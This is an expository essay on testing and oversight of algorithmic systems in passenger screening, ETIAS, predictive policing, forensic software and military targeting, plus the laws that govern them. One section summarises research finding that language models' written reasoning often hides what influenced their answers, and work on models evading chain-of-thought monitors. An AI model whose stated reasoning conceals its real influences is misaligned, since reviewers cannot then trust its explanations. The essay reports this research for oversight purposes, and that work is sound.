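In black-box testing, testers feed a system inputs and study the outputs without examining how the system produces them. The National Physical Laboratory used this method to find out how often police face-matching software makes mistakes, and for which groups.

The same method can show what a model responds to. A tester might take 10,000 stored bookings paid by card, change the payment to cash, leave everything else as it was and run them again. If the system now flags 400 more bookings, the form of payment affects its decisions, even if the supplier says it doesn't. An agency could also tell a traveller that the system would not have flagged her if her booking had shown a card payment. If she did pay by card and the airline recorded it wrongly, she would then know which error to correct.

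The test shows only the effect of the changes that the tester tried. If the model reacts only to cash payment combined with one travel agency, and few of the stored bookings came from that agency, the tester may miss this pattern. Some changes also produce bookings that no real passenger would make, and the model's response to those matters little.

To measure error rates, testers also need to know the right answers. The laboratory knew who all its volunteers were, but a screening agency does not know which of the passengers it let through were smugglers. It could search a random sample of them, but if ten passengers in a million are smugglers, staff would have to search about 100,000 people on average to find one.

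Black-box testing requires permission to run the system, so secrecy can block it too. A tester will learn more about a complex model she can run as often as she likes than about a simple rule she is not allowed to run.

### Screening air passengers in Europe

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the European Union to a Passenger Information Unit, a national office that screens passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Member states may extend this to flights within the EU. The data, called passenger name records (PNR), include the itinerary, means of payment, baggage and travelling companions. Software compares each booking with databases of wanted people and objects, and may also compare it with "pre-determined criteria" meant to find people the police do not yet know. Staff review the hits and pass on those that seem to need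 action.

A review by the European Commission (2020) gives examples of the criteria, including a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. One passenger, previously unknown to the police, matched criteria that staff had written after arresting other smugglers and was carrying four kilograms of heroin. The case shows that the method can work, but not how often, because member states chose which successes to report.

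The Commission also published overall figures, from which one can work out how many hits the reviewers dropped.

| Share of all screened passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Confirmed or passed on after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Flagged passengers whom reviewers dropped | about 84% | about 81% |

For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 and reviewers dropped about 4,800 of them. The European Commission concluded that the systems deliver targeted results, since the great majority of travellers are never flagged. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the directive in June 2022, in case C-817/19, brought by the Belgian association Ligue des droits humains. It concluded from the same review that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. On the published percentages,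 that is right for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019. The two conclusions differ because the Commission considered flagged people as a share of all passengers, while the Court considered false positives as a share of the people flagged. People also use these different totals when they argue about facial recognition in the street.

Both figures depend on the reviewers' verdicts. Some of the passengers whom reviewers referred onward were presumably innocent, so the true share of false positives may be higher, and reviewers may have dropped some real smugglers. The totals also combine hits from databases with hits from risk criteria. A reviewer can often clear someone who merely shares a wanted man's name by checking a date of birth, while a hit based on a suspicious route is harder to clear. If most of the dropped hits were name matches, the figures are weak evidence of how well the criteria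 work.

### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot properly review the hit, and the passenger may lose the chance to show a judge that the result was discriminatory.

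These two reasons cover different systems. If a developer trains a neural network on five years of bookings and then freezes it, the network no longer changes its own criteria, so the argument from the word "pre-determined" may not apply, but the argument from opacity does. The argument from "pre-determined" is the relevant one for a program that adjusts the weights of three readable rules every night, because the program changes without review even though anyone could look up the current weights.

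In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call the exact scope of the ban debatable. An agency could argue that frozen models are allowed because the ban mentions only systems that modify themselves. But the judgment also requires that reviewers be able to check each hit and that passengers be able to understand how the criteria work. Even a frozen model would have great difficulty meeting those requirements if it were a large neural network.

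An agency might also retrain its model every month and have an official approve each version. Nobody can review ten million weights by reading them, so the official would have to rely entirely on tests.

### The human review on which the system depends

A false positive rate of this size did not make the system inappropriate in the Court's view, because people check the hits. But the judges added that its appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of that check, and they set out what it requires:

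- Staff must review every hit individually, looking for discriminatory results as well as false positives.
- Member states must give them clear rules, and the unit must set objective review criteria, so that different reviewers reach similar decisions.
- The unit may pass on a result only if it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- The unit must document its reviews, and the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's where the two differ.

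The criteria must also take account of circumstances both for and against a passenger. The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed agencies to withhold the criteria during the administrative procedure, as long as the passenger can understand how they work and decide whether to go to court. An agency might tell the woman with the one-way ticket that its system uses payment, route and timing, without revealing which combination it flags. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. Although the Court thus accepts temporary secrecy, it treats complexity as a reason not to use a system at all.

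Thönnes and Vavoula object that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many, and that it ignored the effect of a low base rate. They doubt that officials who face thousands of false matches can engage with each one. They also warn of selective adherence, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when it fits their stereotypes. Green and Chen may have seen this in their online workers.

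According to the published figures, reviewers reject four hits in five, so they are not approving whatever the software sends them. But they might still be rejecting the wrong hits, or carefully ruling out people who only share a name with someone in a database while accepting risk profiles without much thought. Separate rejection rates for database matches and risk-criteria matches would help to settle this, as would planted test cases.

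Discrimination is hard to detect in such a system. According to the European Commission, national authorities said that their computers filter out data on race, religion and health, so criteria cannot be based on them. But a criterion can still use a proxy, such as an address in a district where most people belong to one religion, and the Court's ban also covers indirect discrimination. Deleting the sensitive data also prevents testers from using it to compare error rates between groups. An agency could instead test the criteria on artificial bookings or on volunteers who state their background.

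Many states have been slow to act on the judgment. Almost three years after it, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), from the body that brings together Europe's data protection regulators, found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board also reads the judgment strictly, as requiring that the facts used to target travellers be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the automated check begins. If reviewers drop hits from risk criteria as often as they drop hits in general, many of the criteria probably fail this test.

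### ETIAS, the travel authorisation system

The EU plans to screen visitors from visa-exempt countries through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, British travellers will have to fill out an online form and pay €20 for permission to visit 30 countries. ETIAS will check each application against databases and apply screening rules that compare it with indicators of illegal immigration, security and high epidemic risks. Frontex, the EU's border agency, hosts the central unit that identifies these indicators.

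The ETIAS regulation lets the indicators combine an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. If an application produces a hit, officials may not refuse it automatically for that reason, and a national unit has to assess it individually.

These indicators describe personal characteristics, whereas the passenger-records judgment pointed agencies towards how people prepare for a journey and travel. A hit based on personal characteristics is difficult to review. An official can ask a passenger why she took a long and expensive route, but if the system flags an applicant because people of her age, city and occupation have often overstayed, she has nothing comparable to explain.

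The regulation also requires the indicators to be targeted and proportionate. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that the system's fundamental rights guidance board lists "nationality" and "country and city of residence" as examples of prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board's example is an applicant from Detroit, where about 80 per cent of residents are black. This guidance is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which permits both items as components of indicators. Allowing them only in combination with other items could resolve the conflict, but "aged 18 to 25, from Detroit, without a degree" may be just as close a proxy for race as "from Detroit".

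The indicators can also reinforce themselves, as patrol forecasts do. The regulation bases them partly on statistics about groups with abnormal rates of overstaying, refusal at the border and refusal by ETIAS. If an indicator leads officials to refuse more people from one group, the higher refusal rate becomes evidence for keeping the indicator.

ETIAS rules of this kind can be transparent to the staff who write them. Frontex could trace a wrong hit to the indicator that caused it and predict how the rules would treat any new application. Secrecy would keep applicants from examining the rules, but a court can lift it.

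No one yet knows how often the rules will be wrong, because the system is not running. It was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, but The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the official website has removed that date. The European Commission told Which? that it had not set a new one. In September 2026 Newland Chase, an immigration consultancy, said many people now expected the system to start in 2027. Officials could use the delay to test the indicators on past visitors and count how many of those flagged had left on time. However, the EU's new border records contain age, sex and nationality but not education or occupation.

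### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted a list of 426 people whom a computer model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence, and gave their names to local commanders for preventive action. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the RAND Corporation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice*. They matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it and compared their outcomes.

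People on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, so police attention had apparently not protected them. They were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for crimes that had already happened. The researchers also found it unclear how police should use the predictions in the field.

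Of the 405 people killed in Chicago during the year studied, three were among the 426 on the list. The list therefore missed more than 99 per cent of victims, but the people on it were killed at nearly 50 times the city's average rate, although three deaths are too few to measure a rate with any confidence. The model may have found people in real danger and still been no use, because the police had no effective way to help them.

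RAND's results apply to the first version. The department later gave scores from 0 to 500 to hundreds of thousands of people with arrest records. In 2017 the city published the scores without names, along with traits such as age and past arrests, but kept the formula secret. For *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017), Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur of The New York Times used these data to reconstruct most of the formula. Age had a large effect on the score, and gang membership had hardly any. The main obstacle had therefore been secrecy, which outsiders overcame by studying inputs and outputs.

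Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the department had stopped using the scores the previous November. The office's concerns included unreliable scores, officers without proper training, weak controls on who could see the results, and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions. Publishing the formula would have shown the public that an arrest counted even after prosecutors dropped the case, but it would not have fixed the lack of proper training.

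### What a defendant may inspect

Courts have to decide how much of a system to open to examination when its output helps to convict someone. Two New Jersey appeal rulings concerned very different kinds of software.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if he did not. When the defence asked for the source code, Cybergenetics called it a trade secret and pointed to published validation studies. The company's founder added that the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

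The appeal judges ordered access under a protective order, which stops the defence's experts from passing on what they see. They noted that coding faults had come to light in other DNA programs after laboratories began using them. Their order covered documents on testing, design and requirements, bug reports and change logs. From these verification records, an expert can learn what a program should do and where it has failed before, then go straight to the relevant lines of code, which largely answers the point about eight and a half years.

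The validation studies were still valuable evidence because they could show how often the program erred on mixtures like those tested. But they might well miss a fault that only an unusual mixture triggers, so a defendant whose case depends on such a mixture has good reason to examine the code.

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) began with a robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State analysts found no match for a picture from the shop's cameras. The New York Police Department then ran the picture through its own face recognition system and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him out of a photographic line-up. The appeal court held that the defence was entitled to information about the software and its error rates, the original picture and any edited copies, the other candidates the search returned, and the analyst who chose among them.

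For a face match, these records are probably more useful to the defence than code. A programmer can follow the steps of a hand-written DNA program, but cannot tell from reading a face-matching network why it scored one photograph higher than another. Even without understanding the network, the defence might learn from a list of candidates that the software ranked someone else first, or from an edited picture that an analyst had altered the face before searching.

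### Interpretable models or tested ones?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks governments should avoid opaque models in such decisions where they can. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues for interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, whose reasoning people can follow directly. The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a second, simpler one to explain its outputs. Rudin points out that if the second model always agreed with the first, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which.

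Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules against his own record and quickly find a wrong entry. He can also object that treating young men differently from young women is unfair, which he could not do if the model hid the distinction.

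A short list of rules is often about as accurate as an opaque model when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and arrests. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises faces, so a police force that required one would have to give up face recognition software. Rudin and others have built image models that show which parts of known examples they rely on, but these are harder to understand than a short list of rules.

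The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, which was responsible because experience and trials showed that it worked. He thinks insisting on explanation could harm patients if they had to choose between an accurate system that nobody can explain and a less accurate one that everybody can.

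London's argument that systems can be tested rather than explained works for some police systems and fails for others. Testers can establish which photographs show the same person, so they can test a face matcher much as researchers test a drug. An agency that predicts terrorism or future shootings seldom learns whether it was right about the people it did not flag, and its own actions change what happens to the people it did. Where nobody can measure accuracy properly, testing cannot replace explanation. In these cases the data are often a simple table, and an interpretable model would do. Travellers at a border also cannot refuse a risk score as a patient can refuse aspirin.

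The Dutch research organisation TNO holds that AI systems must be able to explain themselves, so that people can prevent conclusions based on unreliable data or mistaken assumptions. Explanations can help people spot a bad criterion even if nobody can list all the good ones. For example, a person who can't list what makes an animal a husky may still see at once that snow in the background is a bad reason to call it one. Robbins's objection that anyone able to judge an explanation could do without the machine therefore goes a little too far.

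### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw the model's inner workings, including the weight it gave to each feature, and others saw only its estimate. When the model used few features, those who saw the workings were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The paper suggests that the extra numbers may have distracted them from what was odd about the flat.

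*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) studied people who judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was roughly as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

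Explanations worked better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Participants solved mazes with an AI that suggested an exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion quick to check, people followed wrong advice less often. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could just as easily solve themselves.

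None of these participants was a border guard or a detective, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. The results are still a warning to agencies that buy an explanation feature as a safeguard. An explanation such as "high risk because of travel pattern" gives a reviewer a reason to accept the rating but little to check. If the explanation is "this booking resembles three earlier smuggling cases, and here are the records", she can read the records and may find that the earlier passengers shared only an airline with this one. An agency can test whether its explanations help reviewers by planting errors and comparing how many they catch with and without the explanations.

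### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency might treat this text as an explanation. If a model gives clear reasons for searching a traveller, the reviewer needs to know whether those reasons led to the recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would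 have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. GPT-4o mini did this systematically on 13 per cent of pairs, and the best model on 0.04 per cent. A low rate is encouraging, but it shows only that a model answers such pairs consistently.

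*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a more hopeful result. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the text usually reveals what the model is doing. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can use a hint about a multiple-choice answer without writing out any steps. Which one applies to a screening assistant depends on how much reasoning its recommendation requires. A prejudice about a traveller's nationality requires no written steps, so it could shape a recommendation without appearing in the text.

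All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. Rewritten reasoning misled the automated graders in Richard and colleagues' example, and it could mislead human reviewers too. A border agency can run the hint test on its own assistant by changing only the nationality on stored applications. If the recommendations change but the written reasons never mention nationality, reviewers should not rely on those reasons to rule out discrimination.

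## What law and policy require

The most detailed rules on military and police algorithms cover weapons that can attack without further orders and software that affects people's rights in peacetime. Systems like Maven, which recommend targets for a person to approve, fall into neither group, so the rules for them are the least detailed.

| Rule | Human judgement | Testing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
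| Directive 3000.09 (US weapons) | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force | Required, with no numerical standard | Sources that staff can audit, but no limit on the age of target records |
| NSPM-11 (US national security AI) | Ability to monitor a system and correct it | Required, with standard methods to follow | No specific duty |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (new weapons) | No separate duty | Whatever the lawyers need to reach a view | No specific duty |
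| EU AI Act (police and borders, not armed forces) | People who can override the system, and two of them for biometric matches, with exceptions | Accuracy and robustness suited to the purpose | Representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible |
| M-25-21 (US civilian federal agencies) | Trained staff for high-impact uses | Before deployment and during use | A written assessment of data quality |
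| UK law on police facial recognition | No dedicated statute | A duty to look into possible bias | Accurate and up-to-date personal data |

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. It adds a second layer of approval for weapons that choose their own targets, but it has no general rule that a person must approve each attack.

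A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group and the operator has therefore not selected the targets.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect staffed bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have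 been exempt.

Exempt weapons must still pass verification and validation, as well as realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and tests repeated after a change must show that critical safety features still work.

The directive sets no failure rate, however. It requires "sufficient confidence", and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. One official is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds. Until those thresholds are set, one programme's managers might accept 300 trials without a failure, while another's might require 30,000.

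A weapon that fails the senior review may not go into service. But all the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The separate testing rules still apply after a waiver, but without the review nobody at that level confirms that the tests took place.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, including target databases and, it seems, decision-support software such as Maven. It would not have required anyone to update the record of the school in Minab, and a missile that reliably hits the coordinates planners enter can pass every test the directive requires.

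### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which fell in September. Late that month, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying reporting by The Washington Post, noted that the revision had not appeared. No new version seems to have been public by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the published policy.

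The memorandum requires the directive to be consistent with the chain of command and with the memorandum's own aims, which are mainly to adopt AI faster and keep it reliable. It does not specify what else should change, but it requires a review of the directive every year. Outsiders disagree about how much of the directive needs rewriting. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

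In NSPM-11, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander who reviews a week of strikes and raises the threshold for the following week has controllability in this sense. Campaigners asked for much more in 2013, when they called for control over each attack.

The memorandum is more demanding on testing. It requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation across the whole national security enterprise, including for software that is not a weapon. It also gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods. Those methods could close the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves around decision support if they measure whether analysts catch wrong targets as well as whether the software runs securely. Outsiders may never learn whether they do, because the memorandum calls for publication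 only where appropriate.

It has no rule on the age or completeness of the data behind a decision. A separate Pentagon instruction, in force since September 2026, comes a little closer. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, have a person approve changes to safety-critical functions, and record the models and significant datasets they used to produce or test software. An investigator could use that record to trace a faulty program, but not to find out when anyone last looked at a building.

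Enforcement under NSPM-11 falls mostly on suppliers. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties, but the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### May a supplier refuse a use?

Those provisions followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces were using on classified networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

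The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Officials answered that they had no plans for either of the excluded uses, but that the government, not a supplier, decides what the armed forces may lawfully do.

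When neither side gave way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

There are good arguments for the Pentagon's position. A supplier does not see classified plans and cannot judge a particular operation, and voters cannot remove it. If the contract were ambiguous, an officer might have to wait for a company's lawyers during an attack. A fixed ban would also still apply after the military's own tests, which Directive 3000.09 already requires, had shown that a system worked.

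Anthropic's argument relies on the fact that an autonomous weapon can be lawful without being reliable. No law sets a maximum failure rate for such weapons, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or partly waive on its own. A developer has usually tested its model far more than any customer has, and knows of failures that have not yet appeared in use. If it sells the model for a purpose it believes is unsafe, it arguably shares responsibility for the result.

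The developer knows how the model behaves across a wide range of inputs, while the armed force knows the weapon, the place and the enemy, which validation requires. Aircraft makers and air forces handle a similar division by stating limits on speed and load, so that a pilot who exceeds them does so knowingly. A contract for an AI model could state the conditions in which the supplier has tested it and require a named official to approve any use beyond them, based on new tests. This would remove the supplier's veto but still give its warnings some force. It would not settle the surveillance exception, which rests on civil liberties concerns that better test results could not resolve.

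The memorandum adopts the Pentagon's position on the veto. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modification helps testing, because an unannounced update could make earlier results worthless. The rule on preventing use is most obviously aimed at a remote off-switch, but an agency could also read it as ruling out contractual bans like Anthropic's. If suppliers cannot refuse a use for which they think a model is unreliable, only the government's own testers can stop that use.

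### Fewer testers and faster approvals

For weapons, much of that work belongs to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 as independent of the officials who buy weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic trials, judges whether the systems it supervises have met them, and sets rules for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year.

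Halving the office reduces the number of people who can tell a service that its trial was too easy, at a time when AI is making trials harder to design. It does not halve the amount of testing, because the armed services run most tests themselves. A Senate proposal for a new command for robotic systems would further reduce independent scrutiny of tests. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would have its own operational test authority, so it could end up judging weapons that it was also responsible for getting into use.

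Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026, of which he issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports, deals with the time that approvals take. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main instructions:

- If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use or test result, approvers must use that documentation to speed up their own decision.
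- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Where tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or conditional approvals while others complete the paperwork.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

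Reusing a test result is sound if the second unit has the same version, settings and surroundings as the first. The wording about the same system and use reflects this, but approvers must largely judge for themselves what counts as a "material change". A gun that passed its trials in an empty desert may be the same system with the same purpose when a unit sets it up beside a civilian airport, and a hurried approver might misjudge whether the airport is a material change.

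The case for fielding weapons quickly is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because soldiers die while officials wait for test reports. Suppose a base expects one fatal drone attack every ten months, and a new gun would stop half of them. A three-month delay would allow 0.15 more fatal attacks on average. If shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill about as many people as a fatal drone attack, fielding the gun at once saves lives as long as its chance of shooting one down is below 5 per cent a month. Commanders can therefore weigh delay against danger, as the memo asks, but they need tests to estimate the danger.

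The officials who run Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme to adopt autonomous systems faster, would rely more on results from the field. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. Exercises are a good source of evidence, and combat shows how a weapon performs against a real enemy better than any trial can. But units are much more likely to notice that a drone missed a tank than that it hit the wrong house. What the Pentagon can learn from combat therefore depends on the investigations that follow, and months after the strike on Minab nobody had ordered the last stage of the normal damage assessment.

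### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including a preliminary one before formal development.

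A lawyer cannot assess an autonomous weapon without test results. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and whether a weapon that picks its targets by image recognition meets that standard depends on how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what weather. An adequate review therefore requires some validation, though Article 36 does not specify how much. The ten-day limit in the counter-drone memo runs only from the day the lawyers have what they need, so it is workable if the engineers have already produced that evidence and should not start if they have not.

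States carry out Article 36 reviews themselves and rarely publish them, and no international body checks the results. Many states are not known to have a regular review procedure. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it is not, an army can change how it selects thousands of targets without an Article 36 review.

Article 57 of the same protocol comes closest to a military rule on data. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, however they found it. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Looking at a recent photograph of a fixed site is often feasible, and commanders who choose to strike a thousand sites in a day have themselves limited the time for it. But courts seldom decide such questions, because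 a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who believed an old record usually had neither.

### The UN weapons talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing a specific rule on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also would have barred states from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for training and developing countermeasures.

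By August 2026 the draft was closer to an engineering specification. A working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), describes clauses that required the weapons it covered to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, along with specific measures for exercising human judgement. The ICRC welcomed the link between these requirements and the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, since a commander cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can anticipate.

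IANS reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards in September, including the requirements for reliability and traceability and for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the experts' final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

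The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. The United States wanted five more years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both terms, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

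Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers this an empty process in which either country can veto binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Both descriptions fit the text, which gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. But the same states will have to agree on that recommendation. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, 2026).

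Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but WGCU notes that the country gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. An agreement on autonomous weapons might have a similar effect on countries that don't join. But inspectors would have a harder job than with landmines, which they can count, because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

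### The EU AI Act and the police

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human judgement, testing and data, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does not cover an image model that an army uses to find vehicles, but it may cover the same model when a border force uses it.

The EU AI Act classes biometric identification and many other police and border uses as "high-risk". Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for these uses to be representative of the people and places concerned and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Authorities that delete such data, as in passenger screening, cannot easily detect or correct bias this way.

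Article 10 covers the data that developers use to build and test a system. For a withdrawn warrant that stays on a watchlist, EU data protection law is more useful, because it requires police to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A person on the watchlist can use that rule to have their entry corrected, but people inside a building that a foreign army's target database labels wrongly have no equivalent right.

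Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. For systems that continue to learn after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later decisions, as happens when arrest records from past patrols determine where police patrol next. Like the Pentagon's directive, the Act does not set a required error rate, leaving that to technical standards and regulators.

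Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and that they remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard against this bias, but the Act does not require an agency to test whether its reviewers catch planted errors.

Article 14 also bars police from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who just follows the first catches no further errors. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The check would matter most in those fields, and a government short of staff has a reason to use the exception.

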